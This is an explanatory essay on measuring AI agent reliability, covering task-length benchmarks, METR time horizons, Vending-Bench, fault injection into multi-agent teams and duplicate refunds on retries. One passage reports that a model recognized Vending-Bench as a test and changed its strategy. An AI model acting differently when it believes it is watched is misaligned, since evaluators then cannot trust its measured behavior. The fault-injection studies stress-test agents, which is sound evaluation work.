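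Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, came out after this test. Princeton's live dashboard for these measures includes a summary, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*. The summary still describes small gains over 24 months and names no individual models, so it doesn't show that the latest releases have closed the gap.

### Making the tasks longer

Task length can mean several things. Chen and colleagues distinguish between the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether a system keeps information between sessions. Evaluators often measure length instead by the time a skilled person would need to complete the task.

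Khanal and colleagues wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long they would take a person: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 to 120 minutes, and longer. Ten open-weight models, each working as a single agent, tried every task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. One harness was a plain loop. The other let the agent keep notes and added them to the agent's instructions at every turn.

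The researchers propose four measures, which vary in usefulness.

The **reliability decay curve** is defined as pass^k plotted against task length, but the curves in the paper show the success rate for a single attempt, so they do not show how often an agent succeeds in all of three attempts.

The **graceful degradation score** gives an agent partial credit for the subtasks it completes. Each task has three to six subtasks, with weights that add up to 1. In a task about a slow database query, finding the cause is worth 0.25, fixing it 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20, so an agent that finds and fixes the cause but breaks the data and fails the tests gets 0.60. The score separates agents that nearly finish long tasks from agents that never get started. It suits work that someone else can complete, but it would be a bad way to grade a task like issuing a refund,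 where the wrong amount shouldn't earn partial credit.

The **variance amplification factor** is the variance of success on long tasks divided by the variance on short ones. The four best models had factors of 2.4 to 2.6 and the other six at most 1.26, which Khanal and colleagues interpret as a mark of capability. But the variance of a pass-or-fail result depends mostly on the success rate p, through p(1 − p), and is small when p is close to 0 or 1. For Qwen3 32B, which passed 72.7% of the shorter tasks and 48.8% of the longer ones, this formula gives 1.26, which matches the reported factor. For DeepSeek V3 it gives 2.2, compared with a reported 2.5. Khanal and colleagues advise choosing models with both a high factor and a high success rate on long tasks. But a model that passed 94% of tasks at every length would have a factor of about 1 and would be the better choice.

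The **meltdown onset point** is meant to detect when an agent stops making sense. It measures the entropy of the last five tool calls, which is zero if all five use the same tool and highest if all five use different ones. The paper's threshold of 1.711 bits can be reached only if the five calls include at least four different tools, so an agent that repeats one call forever never triggers it. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 triggered it most often on the longest tasks (19% and 13% of runs), but they also had the two highest partial-credit scores on those tasks. The paper attributes this to ambitious strategies that get out of control. It could equally mean that these models use more varied tools when they are working well, and Khanal and colleagues have not yet checked the measure against human-labeled runs.

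### Where length hurts

The average partial-credit score across the ten models fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest. It fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks, and from 0.80 to 0.63 on web research. The time a task takes a person is a poor guide here to how much work it takes an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25.

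The ranking of models changed with length too. This table shows single-attempt success rates in the plain harness, with a prediction that the next paragraphs explain:

| Model | Short | Long, predicted | Long, observed | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
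| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 8.1% |

GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place on short tasks to fourth on the longest, but the top four models were within two points of each other on short tasks, so its first place there isn't meaningful. Qwen3 30B is more convincing evidence that rankings change with task length. It matched Mistral 24B and Llama 3.3 70B on short tasks but scored 20 points below both on the longest. According to the paper's text, Llama 3.3 70B rises to third or fourth place on the longest tasks, but the paper's own figures put it sixth.

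Khanal and colleagues argue that success fell faster than independent errors would predict, so errors must be positively correlated, meaning that an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. They calculate the predicted success rate by treating a long task as four short ones and raising the short-task success rate to the fourth power. By this calculation, Qwen3 30B should have passed 33% of the long tasks, but it passed 22%.

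The third column gives the same calculation for all ten models, and the results do not support the claim. Eight of the ten did better than predicted. Besides Qwen3 30B, only GLM-4.5 Air did worse, by 2.3 points, which is within the 8.6-point margin of error. The paper's other example, Mistral Nemo, was below the prediction on medium tasks but above it on long ones. On average, the models also did slightly better on very long tasks than on long ones.

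The argument would fail even if the decline had been steeper, because clustered errors make complete success more common than the product rule predicts. The derivation in the paper's appendix has the sign reversed.

A steep decline would more naturally suggest that long tasks have harder steps. The study's tasks fit this explanation, since a short software task is to fix one wrong index and a long one is to add a login system to a web service. Khanal and colleagues also report that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. They count this as a sign of correlated errors, but a run that ends so early leaves little time for one error to lead to another.

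The harness may also have contributed, because it stopped a run after 70 steps or 120,000 input tokens, whichever came first, and longer tasks are more likely to reach those limits. Repeated notes count toward the same limits, which may be one reason the note-taking harness helped none of the ten models on longer tasks and lowered Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score by 0.14. To separate length from difficulty, an evaluator needs shorter and longer versions of the same task with the same kinds of steps, as in Zhao's experiments, and limits high enough that they rarely end a run.

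### METR's time horizon

METR combines task length and success rate into one number, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For some tasks it has only an estimate.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.
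4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. A GPT-5 agent had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of solving each task in the mixed third, its pass^6 across all these tasks was about 0.34. If it had a 50% chance on every task, its pass^6 would be 0.016, assuming independent runs.

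The latest measurements are in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR (2026) had earlier estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

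Capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", in the words of the update's title, because the earlier tasks had become too easy for agents. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. METR researcher Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours when it came out, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later marked every value above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable.

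The human completion times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate.

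Work without a checkable answer is harder still. Newsroom America describes two such tests from the November update. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Benchmark horizons may not carry over to everyday work either. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work with METR-style estimates for the same models. The estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. He derived them from a general capability index rather than from METR's runs, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. METR also says that its tasks are much cleaner than most real jobs.

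### From 50% to 99%

A business that lets agents issue refunds unattended would want to know the length of task they complete 99% of the time. METR does not report this. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. If one task in fifty had a wrong answer key, an agent that solved every task correctly would score only 98%.

Nor can anyone calculate the 99% horizon safely from the 50% one. For an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 24 hours, three assumptions give:

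| Assumption | 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 21 minutes |
| Logistic curve, 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon | 15 minutes |
| Logistic curve, 80% horizon a sixth of the 50% horizon | 4 minutes |

Earlier METR data gave ratios between a quarter and a sixth, so both logistic rows are plausible. All three results also lie in a range where the time a task takes a human is a poor predictor of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily at other lengths. An agent may therefore succeed about as often on 20-minute tasks as on 4-minute ones, even though the logistic curve predicts less success on the longer tasks.

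METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the trends for 50% and 80% are alike. Even if that is right, the length of the 99% horizon can't be worked out from its growth rate alone. An evaluator who needs 99% reliability on a particular job still needs the 300 or so runs.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Vending-Bench tests much longer runs, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reports that runs of the original version used over 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that derailed. Some agents misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and others got stuck in "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. The breakdowns showed no clear link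 to when the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the cause.

The current version gives the agent $500 to start, covers one year, and uses the final bank balance as the score. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now try to cheat the agent or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 ± $1,181. The $245 difference between the last two is much smaller than either model's margin.

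An average balance can hide a failed run. If four runs end with $12,000 and one with $100, the average is $9,620. The leaderboard also offers a geometric mean, which would be about $4,600 for these runs and makes the failed one much easier to notice. An evaluator could instead set a minimum balance in advance, count each run as a success or failure, and calculate pass^k.

Cost limits how many times a run can be repeated. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fees of $810 per simulated year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Sol's average result of $14,428 comes from six runs. The 299 runs needed to support a claim of 99% reliability would cost about $242,000 with Astra and $31,000 with Sol.

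These are single-agent tests. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can trade or make agreements. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Each game produces three balances, but they depend on one another because a price cut by one agent takes customers from the other two. An evaluator should therefore treat the twelve balances as four observations and resample whole games. When agents cooperate as a team, their results in one run also count as a single observation.

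Repetition also can't remove an error that every run shares. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relays Andon Labs' account of why Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. The agent recognized the test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper, such as how the simulation sets demand. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. More runs would have given a more precise average of this behavior, but would not have shown how the model performs when it believes the business is real.

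A newer test by Andon Labs uses real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 apiece, and could create more agents to help. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. An agent that did nothing would have beaten it, so over such a short period this test fails the empty-run trial for graders.

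## Injecting errors to see how they spread between agents

Repeated runs show how often a team of agents fails, but they contain only the errors that happen to occur. If the intake agent leaves out the refund amount once in 200 runs, an evaluator could wait a long time to see how the other agents respond. Fault injection is quicker because the evaluator deliberately adds an error to a run and observes what the agents do.

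### Planting one error

Suppose the refund team normally works well, and the intake agent's message is "refund 40 euros for one item in order 1182". To find out how much depends on that message, an evaluator can take these steps:

1. Restore the starting state, run the task, and save every agent's input and output.
2. Run the task again without changing anything, to see how much two clean runs differ by chance.
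3. Choose one message and change one thing in it. Here the details of the refund disappear, and the message becomes "refund order 1182".
4. Restore the starting state, replay the saved steps up to that message, insert the changed version and let the agents continue.
5. Compare each agent's input and output with those in the clean run.
6. Grade the end state.

The comparison might look like this:

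| Agent | Output in the clean run | Output with the planted error | What the agent did with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | The item cost 40 euros | The order total is 480 euros | Passed it on |
| Payment | `issue_refund(order_id=1182, amount=40)` | `issue_refund(order_id=1182, amount=480)` | Amplified it |
| Reviewer | Approves 40 euros | Approves 480 euros | Passed it on |

The payment agent amplified the error by turning a vague request into a loss of 440 euros. An agent can also weaken an error, for instance by reporting each item's price along with the total, or correct it by asking the intake agent for the amount. A per-call check would give both runs a perfect score.

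The results are hard to interpret without the second clean run, which shows how many tasks the team loses by chance. Suppose a team solves 100 tasks in the first clean run, 92 of the same tasks in the second, and 60 of the 100 with a planted error. Chance then accounts for about eight of the 40 lost tasks, and the planted error for the other 32.

With enough planted errors, an evaluator could also estimate the recovery rate in the three-state model by counting how often the next agent corrects one. The estimate would apply only to errors like the planted ones, which may be easier or harder to notice than the errors agents make on their own.

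### From single agents to the whole team

Planting an error in every possible message of every task would take a great many runs. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead try to predict the effects of such errors from measurements of individual agents, using a model called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

REPA relies on an observer, a language model that compares a clean run with a perturbed one. It scores how much an agent's input differs between the two runs, from 0 to 1, and does the same for the agent's output. Each comparison gets four scores, for factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance. Two equations then describe each agent:

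input error = A × (errors from the planted source and from earlier agents)

output error = M × input error

A describes how errors from different places combine in the agent's input. M describes how much of the input error remains in its output. If there were only one kind of error, A would be a list of weights and M a single number. With four kinds, both are matrices, so M can also represent a factual error in the input that makes the output irrelevant.

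An invented example with one kind of error and three agents shows how the equations fit together:

1. An input error of 0.5 enters agent 1, which passes on 0.9 of it. Its output error is 0.45.
2. Agent 2 receives that output and halves the error, to 0.225.
3. Agent 3 reads both outputs, gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and passes everything on. The final error is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.36.

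Following each path separately gives the same answer. The direct path from agent 1 to agent 3 carries 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the original error, and the path through agent 2 carries 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18. Together they carry 0.72, and 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36. REPA adds up the paths this way for any workflow with a fixed number of steps. It handles a feedback loop by treating each round as a new agent.

The paths also suggest that repairing agent 1 would help more than repairing agent 2. If agent 1 passed on half as much error as before, the final error would fall to 0.18. If agent 2 removed every error it received, the final error would still be 0.27, because most of the error never goes through agent 2.

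Yu and colleagues estimate A and M by regression from pairs of runs. They can then make predictions for a new task using only the size of the error at its source and the structure of the workflow. Any inaccuracy in the local estimates spreads along the same paths. If agent 1's output error were 0.05 higher than predicted, the forecast for the final error would be 0.04 too low.

The equations assume that a larger error going in always means a larger error coming out. That may be wrong for an agent that checks its input. For example, a reviewer might question a 4,000-euro refund for a 40-euro item but let a 45-euro refund through. The scores also measure difference from the clean run, which may itself be wrong. A change that corrects the answer would then count as an error. Yu and colleagues have the observer score severity separately to distinguish corrections from errors.

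### How well REPA predicts

The tests covered six workflows: a chain, parallel agents that vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh in which agents exchange messages more freely. The agents ran on one of three open models, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3.5-9B or Qwen3.5-122B. They answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

REPA predicted well which conditions would produce the largest final errors. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measurements was between 0.83 and 0.85 for the three models, where 1 means identical order. A direct regression, which predicts the final error from the planted one and ignores the agents in between, reached only 0.36 to 0.58.

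Predictions of the error's size improved much less. On a scale from 0 to 1, REPA was off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average and direct regression by 0.25 to 0.26. Yu and colleagues found the same gap between ranking and size when they extended the test to ten sets of questions. For questions about photosynthesis, the rank correlation was 0.82, but predictions were off by 0.39 on average. An evaluator could use REPA to decide which weak points to test first, but not to estimate how much damage an error would do.

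Even REPA's better ranking may be partly due to an uneven comparison. The direct regression used one set of coefficients for all placements of an error, whether every agent received it or only one, while REPA's equations take the placement into account. Since placement makes a large difference to the outcome, a fairer comparison would fit a separate direct regression for each placement.

The observer is another reason for caution. Yu and colleagues checked their main observer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against the averaged judgments of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 pairs of runs. Agreement was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucination, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They used no human judgments in this check. The check used a different scoring method from the prediction tests, so it doesn't validate the correlations of about 0.84.

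In those prediction tests, the observer also received a description of the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. An observer given this description may report traces of the error in every later message. It would then report similar errors at the source and at the end, which could make the spread look more predictable than it is.

A related method chose which agent to repair. In teams running on Qwen2.5-14B, the researchers replaced some agents' instructions with an order to output a placeholder, then restored one agent's original instructions per run. Accuracy rose from about 0.17 to 0.31 when the method picked the agent, close to the 0.32 of undamaged teams. In a separate test, the method found the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose behavior had changed most. But the disabled agent was always the first in the workflow,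 so always choosing the first agent would have been right every time. These tests used separate equations, so they are not evidence for REPA's forecasts.

### One misinformed agent or a misinformed team

Yu and colleagues also measured how much planted factual errors reduced the accuracy of the final answers. When every agent that read the shared input received the error, average accuracy across the six workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

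The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but it still lost between 21 and 33 points in every workflow when the agents shared the error. The drop also varied by workflow. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 0.38 to 0.08 in the mesh but only from 0.34 to 0.28 in the feedback loop. All of these teams had low accuracy even without planted errors, so teams that are better at the task might respond differently.

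A likely reason for the gap is that when only one agent is misinformed, the others still have the correct text and can contradict or outvote that agent. When the error is in the shared input, the agents may all make the same mistake, and voting doesn't help.

An error in one agent can affect all the others. In the refund team, every other agent works from the intake agent's summary, so they all receive any error in it. When evaluators choose where to plant an error, they should therefore check which agents have independent access to the facts, and count those that don't together as a single point of failure.

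### Stronger models and bad instructions

Agents can also receive a bad instruction. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted 15 kinds of fault in three multi-agent systems, each running once with GPT-5 and once with DeepSeek-V3:

- MetaGPT writes programs. Its agents have roles like those in a software company and work in sequence, with a shared pool of messages.
- Table-Critic answers questions about tables. A judge agent checks the reasoning and can send it back for correction.
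- Camel has two agents, a user and an assistant, which in this test shopped in a simulated online store.

The researchers planted the faults in three ways. They changed the agents' or the user's instructions, rewrote messages and tool calls during the run, or sent messages to the wrong place or too many times. GPT-5-mini wrote the changes that required understanding the text, such as plausible false facts. The robustness score is the share of tasks the team still solves with a fault, counting only those it solves without one.

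| System | Planted fault | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | False facts in an agent's reasoning | 23% | 45% |
| MetaGPT | A plan that cannot work | 44% | 56% |
| MetaGPT | Conflicting roles | 24% | 32% |
| Camel | Conflicting roles | 70% | 61% |
| Table-Critic | Conflicting roles | 91% | 79% |
| Table-Critic | An order to trust another agent, which then makes errors | 71% | 6% |

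In MetaGPT, the stronger model, GPT-5, resisted false facts and bad plans better. Jia and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 comparing what it received with the original task, which was available in the shared pool. It was no better at resisting bad instructions in general. GPT-5 did worse most clearly in Table-Critic, when the researchers told the judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally and then planted errors in that agent's reasoning. The agents still solved 221 of 313 tasks with DeepSeek-V3, but only 22 of 348 with GPT-5.

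Jia and colleagues explain that GPT-5 followed the corrupted instruction more strictly. The annotated logs support this. DeepSeek-V3 agents questioned the planted error in 82% of tasks and corrected it every time they did, while GPT-5 agents questioned it in 30% and never corrected it. The paper also reports that GPT-5's judge accepted the errors in "approximately 93.68%" of its failed cases. But that number is exactly 100 minus the robustness score of 6.32, so it seems to be the failure rate again and adds no evidence about the cause.

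It is debatable whether GPT-5's behavior was a weakness. The order to trust was in the judge's system prompt, where a designer puts instructions that an agent is supposed to follow. If the order had been legitimate, an agent that ignored it would have been at fault. The result does show that a stronger model cannot make up for a checking agent whose instructions rule out checking. In MetaGPT and Camel, the same kind of fault reduced the score to zero with both models.

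### When the planted fault is not what it seems

Some of the faults in this study are also less clear than their names suggest. One example of a supposedly contradictory instruction asks for a program that gives a 10% discount on orders over $100, with the discount never exceeding $5. A program can satisfy this by taking $5 off every order over $100, but Jia and colleagues call the instruction impossible to satisfy. Their example of a failed response is a program that caps the discount at $5.

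Other changes remove information that no agent could restore, such as replacing "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately". An agent that then sorts by date has made a reasonable choice, but a grader that still expects the original order would fail it. The agent should ask the user, but some of the systems had no way to do so. MetaGPT's robustness was at most 13.7% with conflicting or vague instructions, and some of that drop probably comes from grading changed tasks against the original answers.

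An evaluator can avoid this by checking each planted fault first. Someone who sees only the changed run should be able to say what the agents ought to do, whether that means recovering the original value from another source, asking a question or stopping. The grader should then reward that response.

The robustness score has another weakness, because Jia and colleagues ran each task only once without a fault. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the rest, so its overall success rate is 35%. If an evaluator reruns only the tasks the agent solved the first time, the agent will solve about 70% of them, even with no planted fault.

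Without faults, Camel solved 83 tasks (33.0%) with DeepSeek-V3 and 95 (37.8%) with GPT-5. Its robustness scores were all between 61% and 71% under lost information, false facts and conflicting roles. Similar scores for such different faults would be expected if much of the loss came from running the tasks again, but measuring how much the faults caused would require a second run without them. The difference between the two models on conflicting roles could also be due to chance, because Camel had solved so few tasks with either model.

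### Chains in which errors become rarer

Errors do not always grow as they pass from agent to agent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. The main results concern errors the agents made on their own, not planted ones.

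Jamshidi and colleagues split each answer into individual claims, compared the claims with reference facts, and also had a language model judge them. They used the results to calculate a hallucination score between 0 and 1. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. They call the ratio of the last score to the first, 0.644, the amplification factor, although a value below 1 means the score went down.

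Over the same steps, however, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The two measures can move in opposite directions because the hallucination score is not the share of false claims. The paper's formula gives a score above zero even to a claim that matches a reference fact perfectly.

The score is also an average over all the claims in an answer, so it can improve without any agent correcting an error. If four of ten claims are unsupported, and the next agent keeps all ten and adds five supported ones, the unsupported share falls from 40% to 27%. To find out whether an agent corrects errors, an evaluator has to follow individual claims from one answer to the next. A planted error makes this easier because the evaluator knows which claim to look for.

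Each agent in these chains received the original question along with all the earlier answers, so it could ignore a bad answer and start again. The result is encouraging for teams that pass the original request along, but it provides little evidence about the refund team, where only the first agent sees the customer's message.

### The 17-fold figure

A much-quoted result seems to suggest the opposite, that errors multiply in a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave teams and single agents the same overall budget. It reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a team with an orchestrator amplifies them only 4.4 times.

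This cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would have a failure rate only 1.87 times as high.

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate of the extra work caused by failures of coordination, based on the tokens (pieces of text) in the traces. The paper's average success rates allow a direct calculation of the ratio of failures:

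| Structure | Success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Amplification estimated from traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator with other agents | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator and direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, while the other three kinds of team failed about as often as a single agent. The paper's text gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the ratio of team to single-agent failure rates, but by these averages only the independent agents fall within it. The debating agents had the second-highest amplification but also the highest success rate, which is another reason not to treat the last column as a measure of failure.

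Kim and colleagues also tested whether amplification predicted success across their 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. Once they accounted for efficiency, overhead and other factors, amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658). Its interaction with single-agent performance was significant (p = 0.022), but not after they corrected for the number of effects they tested. The analysis was not well suited to the question because it used a single amplification value for each of the five structures, so it could hardly separate amplification from other differences between the structures.

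The independent agents did poorly in this study because nothing checked their answers. Each agent worked on the task alone, and the software then joined their answers together. No agent compared the answers or voted on them, so a wrong answer from one agent went into the final output next to the right ones. This is a fair test of what happens without checking, but it doesn't apply to systems in which independent agents vote.

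### Why studies favor different structures

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the best-known fault-injection study of team structure, introduced mistakes into agents' messages in six multi-agent systems. It compared three structures: a line, a flat group of equals, and a hierarchy in which one agent stands above others that talk to each other. Performance fell least in the hierarchy, by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two.

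Jia and colleagues instead recommend closed loops, in which a judge can send work back. When they planted a plan that could not work, Table-Critic kept more than 89% of its successes, while MetaGPT's linear process kept as little as 44%. But Table-Critic was answering questions about tables and MetaGPT was writing programs, so the loop may have helped, or a bad plan may do less harm when the task is to read a table. An evaluator would have to run both structures on the same tasks to tell which explanation is right.

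Kim and colleagues compared structures on the same tasks, and the best structure depended on the task. On questions for financial analysts, single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time and teams with an orchestrator 63.1%. Different agents could research separate parts of a question, such as company filings and news, at the same time. In PlanCraft, where agents make items in Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and teams with an orchestrator only 28.2%. Each step there depends on the one before, so the teams used much of their budget on messages about work that one agent could do alone.

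These results include errors of every kind, along with the costs of coordination, so they measure something different from what Huang and colleagues measured. A hierarchy may lose little when one of its agents makes mistakes and still do worse than a single agent when no errors are planted. Evaluators should report each structure's success rate with and without the planted error. If one team falls from 90% to 70% and another from 40% to 38%, the second has the smaller drop but still succeeds much less often.

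Where an error is planted also matters a great deal. With GPT-5, Table-Critic scored above 89% when the error was in a plan and 6% when it was in the judge's instructions, which were among the highest and lowest scores in its study. A structure that relies on one agent to check the others handles their errors well but is very vulnerable to errors in the checker.

Which of two systems ranks higher can depend on which agent makes the error. Suppose a hierarchy with one orchestrator and three workers finishes 95% of its tasks when a worker makes an error and 20% when the orchestrator does. A chain of four agents finishes 70% of its tasks wherever the error occurs.

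| Where the evaluator plants errors | Hierarchy | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the workers | 95% | 70% |
| Equally often in each of the four agents | 76% | 70% |
| Half in the orchestrator, half in the workers | 58% | 70% |

All three rows describe the same two teams. Injecting errors only into workers would make the hierarchy look better, while injecting them mostly into the orchestrator would make the chain look better.

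Access to information can matter more than how the team is organized. Kim and colleagues found that agents failed to use previously established information in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator, 24.1% with independent agents, and between 15.8% and 25.2% with a single agent. They report that the orchestrator reduced this rate by 66.8%, but the reduction is only about 47% when measured from the bottom of the single-agent range instead of the top. MetaGPT kept over 90% of its successes after losing important information, which Jia and colleagues credit to its shared message pool, where later agents could look up what was missing.

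For the refund team, this suggests testing two changes separately. One version would add an orchestrator that sees only the intake agent's summary. The other would keep the four agents as they are but attach the customer's message to every handoff. If the evaluator then deletes the amount from the summary, the orchestrator has nothing to check the summary against, while any agent in the second version could find the 40 euros in the customer's message.

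The report should give separate results for each place where errors are injected, as the table above does. To combine them into one number, the evaluator needs to know how often real errors arise in each agent. If nine in ten of the refund team's errors begin in the intake agent's summary, a test that plants errors equally in all four agents gives that summary a weight of only 25%.

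## Testing retries, recovery and actions that cannot be undone

Evaluators can also inject faults between an agent and the service it calls. Suppose the refund team has made no mistakes, and the payment agent calls `issue_refund(order_id=1182, amount=40)`. The payment service sends the customer 40 euros, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The harness reports a timeout, the agent sends the same call again, and the customer receives 80 euros in total.

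Both refund calls are well formed and have the right amount, so a per-call check passes both and misses the duplicate refund. Giving up after the timeout is also risky, because the first request may never have reached the service, leaving the customer with no refund. The agent sees the same timeout in either case. A rule allowing one refund call per run wouldn't help, since it would also block the retry when the first call had never arrived.

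### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Refunding a whole charge is often idempotent, because the service rejects the second attempt. Refunding 40 euros from a 480-euro order is not, so a careless agent could issue that refund twelve times and return the full 480 euros.

Payment services such as Stripe therefore accept an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request per key. If another arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result and moves no money.

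This works only if the retry has the same key as the original. Conventional software can store a request and resend it unchanged, but Wang and colleagues point out that a language model writes the request again and may write it differently. Suppose the refund call has a `reason` field and the harness computes the key from all the arguments. If the agent writes "damaged item" the first time and "item arrived damaged" the second, the keys differ and the service issues the refund twice.

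*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that computes the key only from selected fields and recognizes repeats for 24 hours by default. A key made from the order number and the amount, for example, would ignore the reason, but it would also block a legitimate refund of 40 euros for a second item in the same order. With a team of agents, it is safer for the harness to create one key when the customer's request arrives and attach it to every attempt at that refund. Otherwise an orchestrator that learns of the timeout could give the job to another payment agent, which would create a new key.

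### Lost, late and repeated writes

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate an action in LIMBO, a sandbox that simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment. Nine recent models, each working as a single agent, did twelve kinds of task while the sandbox injected faults into chosen calls. The grader checks a ledger of everything the services carried out, so a double charge counts even if the agent refunds it later. The whole study covers 25,930 runs.

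The six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had these results:

| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the response was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the service returned an error | Server error | 8% |
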